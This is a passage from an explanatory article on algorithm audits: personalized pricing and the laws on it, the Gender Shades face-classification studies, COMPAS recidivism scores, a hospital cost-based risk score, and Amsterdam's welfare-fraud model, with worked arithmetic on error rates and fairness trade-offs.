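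In Portland, the investigators also matched volunteer riders with volunteer drivers and compared their receipts. They calculated that the companies kept between 43% and 49.5% of each fare. Uber says it keeps about 20% after insurance costs. It also notes that the drivers were waiting beside the riders, which lowered their pay because part of it depends on the distance to the pickup. This criticism is fair, but analyses of ordinary trips have also put the companies' share near half.

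### From a price difference to a harm

An auditor can detect a price difference by comparing two prices for the same thing, but showing that it harmed someone also requires knowing what that person would otherwise have paid. The Instacart investigators compared everyone with the shoppers who got the lowest prices, and by that standard 92% of the volunteers in Seattle overpaid. But 62% of the volunteers got the highest of four prices for a box of crackers, $4.89. If that was the normal price, most of them paid it and the rest got a discount.

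A third possible baseline is the single price that a company would charge if it had to treat everyone alike. Outsiders can't observe that price, but personalized pricing could compare well with it. Consumer Reports cites a 2017 study by two University of Chicago professors, who found that personalized prices could raise one company's profits by 55% while lowering prices for more than 60% of its customers. The other customers would pay more, and whether the result is fair depends partly on who they are.

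Identifying the losers takes more people than finding a difference does. Suppose that basket totals have a standard deviation of 2.5% and that 20 of 193 shoppers belong to some minority. The standard error of the difference between the minority and everyone else is

2.5% × √(1/20 + 1/173) ≈ 0.6%,

so the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points either way. If Instacart had charged that minority 1% more, or $174 a year on its estimate of a family's spending, a study of this size would probably have missed it. The volunteers were also not representative. Consumer Reports recruited many of them from its own members, and all of them had to be comfortable with video calls and screenshots.

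Public trip records give researchers larger samples, but they include locations and not riders' demographics. One study of Chicago found higher Uber and Lyft fares for trips connected with lower-income and nonwhite neighborhoods. Lyft called the study "deeply flawed" for relying on neighborhood demographics. The objection has some merit, since a wealthy visitor may take a ride from a poor neighborhood, and fares there may be higher because fewer drivers are nearby. Still, residents who pay more have reason to complain, whatever the cause.

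Most of these audits also record offers rather than purchases. Hannak and colleagues measured the order in which hotels were listed but not which ones people booked, and a shopper can undo the steering with one click by sorting the list by price.

### The law on personalized prices in late 2026

Price discrimination against consumers is generally legal in the United States. Hannak and colleagues explain that the federal law against price discrimination, the Robinson–Patman Act of 1936, covers manufacturers and distributors. At the time of their paper, it was unclear whether a shop could legally vary its prices by race or religion.

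New York was the first state to require companies to tell consumers when an algorithm uses their personal data to set a price. The notice must read: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The governor signed the law in May 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act*, and it took effect that November. Violations can cost up to $1,000 each, and the law has survived a free-speech challenge from the National Retail Federation, as reported in Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026). Groundwork Collaborative doubts that the notice helps shoppers much, because it does not show which data the company used or whether that data raised or lowered the price. In January 2026 the state attorney general's office used the law to question Instacart, asking for its agreements with 14 retailers and brands and complaining that its disclosures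 were buried behind fine print.

Several states have gone further and banned some forms of personalized pricing. Maryland and Connecticut acted first, and New Jersey's governor signed a ban on July 23, 2026, according to ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026). New York's legislature passed its own ban, the One Fair Price Act, on June 4. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to act on it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). By mid-November the New York City Council had approved a separate ban, the second by an American city, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

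The state bill prohibits individual prices based on data such as purchase history, location or income, but permits dynamic pricing, coupons, loyalty programs and standard promotions. Olshan's *Not Coming to a Retailer Near You* concludes that everyone would pay the same price for the same product, which seems too optimistic. If Instacart's tests were as random as it claims, they used no personal data, so such a ban might not have stopped them. Discounts are also the part of the fare that Uber and Lyft admit to personalizing.

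The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported in January 2025 that retailers were using outside firms to tailor online prices to shoppers' locations and browsing. On August 19, 2026, it proposed a policy under which companies that personalize prices without saying so could face charges of deception. Companies would have to disclose the practice and the types of data they use (Durbin, 2026, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*). The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it lacks the authority to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances. The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0 and took comments until September 25 (DLA Piper, 2026, *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing*). Members of Congress have introduced bills for a national ban.

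One of the proposal's examples of pricing that would concern the FTC, listed by Willkie (2026), is a ride-hailing company charging more when a customer has no competing app on their phone. Outside auditors could test for this by comparing prices on pairs of phones that differ only in whether the rival app is installed, and using identical pairs to measure random price differences.

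## Face analysis: the Gender Shades study and its follow-up

Face software suits a benchmark audit, which compares error rates between groups, because auditors can check the software's answers against known facts about the people in the photographs. In a price audit, they can only estimate what a shopper would otherwise have paid.

Face software does three main jobs. Detection finds a face in a picture. Analysis estimates a trait, such as age or gender. Recognition matches faces, either to verify that two photographs show the same person or to search a database for someone. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told Congress that she founded a campaign group, the Algorithmic Justice League, after face analysis software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. Her best-known audit, conducted at MIT with Timnit Gebru, tested gender classification,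 the part of face analysis that labels a face male or female.

### A test set made from parliaments

Developers already measured accuracy on standard collections of photographs, but light-skinned men dominated them. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that LFW, a widely used set of celebrity faces, was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One face recognition system had scored 97.35% on LFW, but its developers had not broken the score down by race or gender.

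Buolamwini and Gebru labeled two newer collections by skin type. IJB-A, a US government set of 500 public figures, was supposed to be geographically diverse, yet 79.6% of the people in it had lighter skin. In Adience, a set made for testing gender and age classification, the figure was 86.2%. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, or about 22 people, so a single mistake would change their error rate by more than four percentage points. Some other collections were gathered with face detection software, so they left out any face the software missed.

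The researchers therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had unusually high proportions of women, and the populations of the African and Nordic countries are near opposite ends of the range of skin color. The portraits were also easy to obtain legally because government websites published them under permissive licenses. Women made up 44.6% of the set and people with darker skin 46.4%.

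The researchers labeled skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and include people of many skin colors. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk. Three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white, so it distinguishes poorly between darker shades. Three people, including both researchers, labeled the portraits, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. For the analysis, the researchers combined types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", which reduced the effect of small labeling errors. They assigned gender from each person's name, title and appearance.

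### Error rates in four groups

In April and May 2017 the researchers tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and Face++ sold to software developers. Face++ belongs to the Chinese company Megvii. The researchers included it partly because earlier studies had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems each tended to work better on their own region's faces. The table gives the percentage of each group that the software labeled with the wrong gender:

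| Group | Share of test set | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0%* | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

*Probably a misprint for about 9.5%, the value that fits the study's totals for Face++.

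A customer who saw only the bottom row would think that Face++ was right 90% of the time, which might be acceptable for sorting a photo library. That figure is an average of the four error rates, weighted by the size of each group. With the corrected value for lighter-skinned women,

0.213 × 34.5% + 0.250 × 0.7% + 0.233 × 9.5% + 0.303 × 0.8% ≈ 10.0%.

Darker-skinned women account for more than 7 of those 10 points. The average also depends heavily on who is in the test. In IJB-A, the four groups make up 4.4%, 16.0%, 20.2% and 59.4% of the people, in the same order. With those shares and the same four error rates, the overall error would be about 4%, so Face++ could have advertised about 96% accuracy while still mislabeling a third of darker-skinned women.

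Comparing error rates by gender and by skin type separately reveals more than the overall average but still understates the problem. Face++ mislabeled 21.3% of women and 0.7% of men, and 16.5% of people with darker skin and 4.7% of those with lighter skin. The 21.3% and 16.5% figures are well below the 34.5% error rate for darker-skinned women because each averages those women with a group that fared much better. The comparison by skin type also suggests that Face++ had trouble with darker-skinned men, but it made fewer mistakes on them than on any other group.

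Face++ mislabeled 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Its error rate was 8.7 points higher for lighter-skinned women and 0.1 points lower for darker-skinned men. If the effects of gender and skin color simply added up, it would have mislabeled 9.4% of darker-skinned women. The actual rate was 25 points higher, a gap that appears only when an auditor examines the two traits together, which researchers call an intersectional analysis. Government testers had already reported in 2015 that gender classifiers did worse on women, so the main new finding of Gender Shades was how unevenly those errors fell among women.

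Image quality could have explained the gap in error rates, because nearly all the darker-skinned people were African legislators and the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker skin. Among darker-skinned women, the error rates were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, while none of the three systems mislabeled any lighter-skinned women. This group included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so their true error rate could have been as high as 10%, which is still well below the rates for darker-skinned women.

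This check makes poor photographs an unlikely explanation for most of the difference, but it does not show that skin color itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender, such as hairstyles, that were rare in the companies' training data. The companies did not disclose that data, so outsiders could not test the idea.

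### The 2018 retest

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits in August 2018 through new versions of the three classifiers and through two that the original audit had not covered, one from Amazon and one from Kairos, a small face recognition company.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
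| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies from the first audit had improved most on darker-skinned women, and none had a higher overall error rate than before. Amazon and Kairos mislabeled none of the lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for their worst groups were 31.4% and 22.5%, respectively.

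Raji and Buolamwini attribute much of the improvement to the way Buolamwini and Gebru released their findings. They sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017 with the company names removed, then named all three publicly in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini compare this process to computer security, where researchers tell a company about a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period. Earlier auditors had often kept vendors anonymous, which put no public pressure on them, or had named only one. When an audit names several competitors, a company that fixes its product makes the others look worse.

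### Whether public naming made the difference

The retest shows that companies could greatly reduce these errors within months. It is weaker evidence that they did so because the audit had named them. Amazon and Kairos serve as a comparison group, but nobody had run the portraits through their software at the time of the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they therefore cannot compare rates of improvement. If Amazon had mislabeled 50% of darker-skinned women in 2017, it would have improved about as much as Microsoft and IBM without appearing in the audit. Face analysis may also have been improving across the industry as developers adopted newer methods and larger datasets.

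IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them. But the private warning, rather than the publication, could have prompted the changes. IBM released its update after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. These counts appear to start from the December notice, because Buolamwini presented IBM's new results at the study's public launch in February. IBM must therefore have done most of the work before the study publicly named it. The prospect of bad publicity may still have motivated IBM, and a private warning with no publication to follow might have achieved much less. Microsoft may have had another source of information, since Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time.

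Amazon's timeline is no clearer. Buolamwini emailed its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in the summer of 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). Amazon says it made significant improvements that November, two months before the retest became public. By then, the American Civil Liberties Union had also put public pressure on Amazon by publishing its own test of the company's face recognition.

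The founder of Kairos had responded publicly to Gender Shades and took the issue seriously, yet the company's software still mislabeled more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. This suggests that awareness of the problem is not enough to fix it, although Kairos, as a small company, may have just needed more time or money.

A later test provides some of the evidence that the retest lacked. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, collected photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups, and in October 2019 tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered. They also tested tasks other than gender. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of the four groups:

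| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 points | 0.50 points | 19.10 points |
| Age, within 8 years | 29.47 points | 29.10 points | 11.21 points |
| Smiling or not | 8.02 points | 9.75 points | 3.00 points |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 points | 6.71 points | 10.50 points |

The small gender gaps show that Microsoft and Amazon had not merely tuned their software to the parliamentary portraits, even though a company could have rebuilt that test set from the information in Gender Shades. But both companies' software still had gaps of about 29 points on age, and Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the task that auditors have publicly tested.

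The pattern fits that explanation well, though it doesn't rule out others. Estimating age is much harder than classifying gender, and software that is right more than 99% of the time has almost no room for a gap between groups. The test also used only about 400 photographs of 20 people for each group, so Microsoft's gap of 0.25 points amounted to one photograph. The celebrities were among the most photographed people in the world, so the companies may have trained their software on photographs of some of them.

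### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the retest as soon as it appeared. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud computing business, called the study's conclusions false and misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He mainly objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis but drawn conclusions about facial recognition. Amazon's Rekognition service does both, using different technology and training data for each. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about news coverage of the study.

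The distinction is correct. A system that mislabels the gender of 31% of darker-skinned women will not necessarily misidentify 31% of them in a police search. Buolamwini replied that any system that analyzes faces needs testing for bias and that the tasks are connected, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Software has to detect a face before it can do anything else with it, and police can use a gender label to narrow a search. These connections justify auditing gender classification, even though the audit does not measure recognition errors.

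Wood also objected that the researchers had not reported a confidence threshold. Rekognition gives each answer a confidence score, and Amazon told police to use only matches that scored at least 99%. Raji and Buolamwini had accepted whichever gender label got the higher score, however low.

The choice of confidence threshold can change the result greatly. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only answers with a confidence above 99%, while the retest found 16.97%. Suppose the software mislabels 17 of 100 women. If a threshold removes its 42 least certain answers, including 15 of the mistakes, only 2 of the remaining 58 answers are wrong, or 3.4%. The error rate falls only because the software now gives no answer for 42 women. An audit that uses a threshold should therefore also report how many people in each group get no answer.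 In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were lowest for darker-skinned women, so a high threshold would probably have excluded more of them than of any other group.

Buolamwini replied that software can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, and that customers often keep the default settings. Soon afterward, a police customer supported her second point when the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told a reporter that it did not set or use a confidence threshold. The office later said that it used matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions. Amazon's recommendation is a fair standard for judging what the software can do, but an audit of its effects on people has to use the settings that customers use.

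Amazon also objected that the researchers had used an outdated version. Buolamwini answered that some customers would still be using it. Amazon said it had found no significant difference in accuracy when it tested the new version on 12,000 photographs of men and women of six ethnicities. Buolamwini could not assess that result because Amazon had not released enough information about the photographs. The later celebrity test supports Amazon's claim to have fixed gender classification, but not its criticism of the earlier result.

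### Binary labels and calls for a ban

Gender Shades used two gender categories because the software it tested did. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that this leaves out transgender identities, and noted that the companies did not explain whether their labels referred to biological sex or gender identity. AI researchers who wrote an open letter defending the retest also criticized Amazon's binary labels. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* reported that they cited work by Os Keyes, who had found that few studies of automatic gender recognition considered transgender people.

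Raji and colleagues argue that classifying gender can cause harm even when the label is correct, for example by reinforcing stereotypes. They add that an audit may make the task seem legitimate by pressing companies to do it better. An audit can also draw attention away from people outside its categories. Face software had locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts, and an audit of two genders and two skin types would have missed this failure.

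Efforts to close the gap can also harm the people they are meant to help. IBM responded to the audit by building a more varied collection of faces, Diversity in Faces, from photographs on Flickr. The photographers had allowed others to reuse the pictures, but neither they nor the people photographed had agreed to the pictures' use in face recognition research.

Some critics want less face recognition, however accurate it is. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) presents the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous in police hands even if it makes no mistakes. If that is right, an audit that leads a company to fix its software's errors may make a surveillance tool easier to sell. Testimony published by House Oversight Committee Democrats similarly warned that weak standards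 could become "checkbox certification", which vendors would use to call a product safe without considering how customers use it.

Buolamwini also thought that better accuracy was not enough. In her 2019 testimony she asked Congress to stop police from adopting face recognition until rules were in place, citing threats to privacy and civil liberties as well as errors. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to three federal agencies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported regulation but argued that a ban on all government use would go too far, mentioning attempts to find missing children in India. The audit helped the campaign for restrictions by showing that the products were unreliable. But an argument for a ban that depends only on unequal errors no longer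 works once a company corrects them, so supporters of a permanent ban also need the civil-liberties argument.

### Later tests of face recognition

In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, directly tested 189 face recognition algorithms, covering most of the industry. In one-to-one matching, false positives (matches between photographs of two different people) were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates, and Gender Shades had also found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. Amazon had been right that gender classification could not measure the accuracy of recognition, but NIST found large racial differences in recognition too.

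One group's false match rate can be 100 times another's even when both rates are low. Suppose software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons for one group and once in 1,000 for another. A phone's owner might never notice errors at either rate. But if police compare one photograph with 10,000 strangers from the same group, they should expect 0.1 false matches for the first group and 10 for the second. How serious the gap is therefore depends on the size of the search and on what officers do with the results.

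In June 2020, during widespread protests over racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its technology until a federal law regulated it. The audits had provided evidence against these products, but the timing suggests the protests were the more immediate cause. Accuracy alone would not explain Microsoft's decision, since the company had already nearly eliminated the gap that the auditors measured.

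Other suppliers remained, and governments have continued to use facial recognition. During a 2026 immigration enforcement campaign in Minnesota, federal agents scanned people's faces with a smartphone tool called Mobile Fortify and searched several government databases. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) describe this in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* and argue that Black migrants suffer most from the technology and that its unequal effects often go unexamined.

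The most recent figures are in CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), which cites research connected with a London police pilot of face recognition on officers' phones. Black women had the highest false positive rate, at 9.9%. CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, is reporting this number secondhand. The rate also depends on the chosen threshold, so it may not apply to other settings. It is not comparable with the 34.5% error rate for gender labels in 2017.

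In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported on facial recognition searches that compare images from past incidents with stored photographs. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays coverage in *The Guardian*, the inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some officers had uploaded blurred images or pictures with several faces. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and that they had to make further inquiries before acting on it.

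## Risk scores in courts and hospitals

A benchmark audit like Gender Shades checks software against answers the auditors already have. A risk score predicts something that has not happened yet, so an auditor needs records of who got which score and what happened to those people later. Companies and agencies rarely release both kinds of record. Two of the best-known algorithm audits examined risk scores, one in a Florida county's courts and one in a hospital, though some reviewers exclude such scores from the field because ordinary people cannot query them.

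### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

Northpointe, a private company, developed COMPAS, a set of scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

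ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters got their data in 2016. Florida has strong open-records laws, and the sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases and found errors in 3.75% of them.

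The reporters counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offense within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and missed court dates. They treated medium and high scores together as "higher risk", because Northpointe's own guide says that both attract more interest from supervising agencies than low scores do. This gave the following results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
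|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% of 3,696 | 39% of 2,454 |
| False positive rate: rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.8% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate: rated low, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% (532 of 1,901) | 47.7% (461 of 966) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63.0% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59.1% (505 of 854) |

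ProPublica based its charge of racial bias on the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have been rated low risk.

Northpointe disputed the analysis in a letter to ProPublica and later argued that a higher-risk score meant about the same thing for Black and white defendants, since roughly six in ten of the people who got one in each group reoffended. By this standard, the score was, if anything, slightly harsh on white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked ProPublica's and Northpointe's claims on ProPublica's data and found both correct.

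Other objections matter less. Some critics thought ProPublica should have counted only scores above 7 as high risk, but Chouldechova found a large gap in error rates at that cutoff too. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important data-processing error. When ProPublica had less than two years of data on people, it kept those who had been arrested again but dropped those who had not. This inflates the reoffending rates in the top and bottom rows. It affects the error rates much less, because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not.

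ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same age, gender, criminal history and later reoffending. This figure is weaker evidence of bias because the calculation left out most of the questionnaire answers that go into the score.

### Why the two standards conflict

ProPublica wanted equal error rates, and Northpointe wanted a score to mean the same thing for everyone. An invented example shows why a score usually cannot do both. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend and 30 of the 100 in group B. A score rates people "high" or "low", and in both groups 60% of those rated high and 20% of those rated low reoffend. Only one split of each group fits these numbers:

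| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 75, of whom 45 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Rated low | 25, of whom 5 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

In both groups, 60% of the people rated "high" reoffend, yet people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high in group A as in the other group. Group A has more reoffenders, so more of its members must be rated high to keep the figure at 60%, and four in ten of those extra people will not reoffend.

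Now suppose the developer changes the score so that, in each group, it wrongly rates 20% of non-reoffenders high and misses 40% of reoffenders. In group A, 30 of the 40 people rated high reoffend (75%). In group B, 18 of the 32 people rated high reoffend (56%). The error rates are now equal, but a judge has reason to worry more about a high-rated defendant from group A than one from group B.

Chouldechova put the relationship in one formula:

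FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, *p* is the base rate (the share of the group that reoffends), and PPV is the share of people rated high who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same FPR and FNR unless the score produces no false positives. For Black defendants in Broward County, the formula gives 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720, or 44.8%. If white defendants had the same PPV and FNR but kept their own base rate, their false positive rate would be about 27%. Most of the gap ProPublica found therefore follows from the difference in recorded reoffending.

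Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that express probabilities. They required that a score of 30% mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group, that people who reoffend have the same average score in each group, and that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in each group. All three conditions can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to human judges, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's estimates would not avoid the conflict. Chouldechova credits Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues with independently reaching the same conclusion as hers.

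Some scores can still be fairer than others under the theorems, which leave open which standard of fairness to prefer. Chouldechova argues that the choice depends on how people use the score. If a high rating leads to a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that people who would not reoffend are punished more, on average, in one group than in the other. Suppose a rating of medium or high adds ten months to a sentence. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of about 2.1 months more than white defendants who would not reoffend (10 × (0.448 − 0.235)). If a high rating instead brought extra support, the same gap would favor Black defendants.

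### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. These programs are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose who gets a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a widely used commercial risk score designed for this purpose. Tools like it cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. A large academic hospital gave the researchers the scores, the data used to calculate them and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers had no contact with the developer until they had finished the analysis.

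The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their score was above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for a decision. The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. Laboratory results also showed worse diabetes, blood pressure, anemia and kidney function among Black patients at a given score.

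The software did not use race as an input. The problem came from its label, the outcome that developers train a model to predict. The program was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the developer trained the software to predict the next year's medical costs. This was standard in the industry and looked reasonable, because sicker people usually cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, lower trust in doctors, and how doctors treat Black patients.

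The score was close to unbiased as a forecast of cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. An auditor who checked the predictions only against cost, the outcome the developer had chosen, would have passed the algorithm.

The researchers estimated how many patients this affected by simulating a fairer selection. They took a white patient just above the cutoff and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally sick. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

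The second figure comes from the swaps. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) mistakenly attributes it to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues tested replacement labels separately, by training new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the avoidable costs of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share, but the swaps produced a much larger increase.

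Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score.

The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the developer then changed only the model's label, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When the study appeared, they were working together, unpaid, on a version for future release. The 84% reduction was measured in a test, so it may not apply to what later customers received.

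### Choosing a measure and choosing a target

ProPublica and Northpointe could accept every number in the table and still disagree about which row defined fairness, so more data would not have settled their argument over COMPAS. In the hospital case, Obermeyer and colleagues used the kind of standard that Northpointe preferred and tested whether a score meant the same thing for both groups. They found that the same score corresponded to similar costs in both groups but different levels of illness. Since the program existed to help sick people, few would defend cost as the better test, and the developer could reduce the bias without giving up another fairness standard that anyone was defending.

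The COMPAS score may have a target problem as well. It predicts arrests, and police do not arrest everyone who commits a crime. Suppose half of each of two groups reoffends, but police catch 80% of the reoffenders in the first group and 60% in the second. The recorded rates will be 40% and 30%, and a score that matches them will look accurate while overstating the first group's risk relative to the second's. The hospital had laboratory results to check its label against, but nobody has a list of crimes that never led to an arrest. ProPublica's data therefore cannot show how much of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects behavior and how much reflects policing.

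When a score is trained to predict a flawed target, adding information can also make it worse. For example, a defendant's neighborhood may help a model predict arrest because police patrol some areas more heavily, while revealing little about the defendant's conduct. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the hospital case to examine how the choice of inputs matters alongside the choice of label. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue more broadly that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has set the objective.

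### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Both problems arose in Amsterdam, which spent years building a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more errors among them and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates such systems across Europe, described the project in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025). The account is unusually detailed because the city cooperated. Privacy law prevented officials from sharing individual records, so the reporters wrote the tests, the city ran them on the data, and the reporters received only totals for each group. The reporters had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

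The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which was gender or ethnicity. A flag did not mean rejection, but investigators could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The reporters calculated four measures for the original version:

| Share of applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all | 17.7% | 13.7% |
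| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

As with COMPAS, the model's false positive rate suggests bias against the minority, while the reliability of its flags suggests a slight bias the other way. The city chose the measure in the second row as its standard to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

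To reduce the gap, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. Before the change, people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, and afterward this difference nearly disappeared. But the gap in the reliability of flags grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

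The theorems show that groups cannot be equal on every measure at once when base rates differ, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes a little too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. In November, the city announced it would shelve the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city had spent hundreds of thousands of euros on the project, which a council of welfare recipients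 had sharply criticized.

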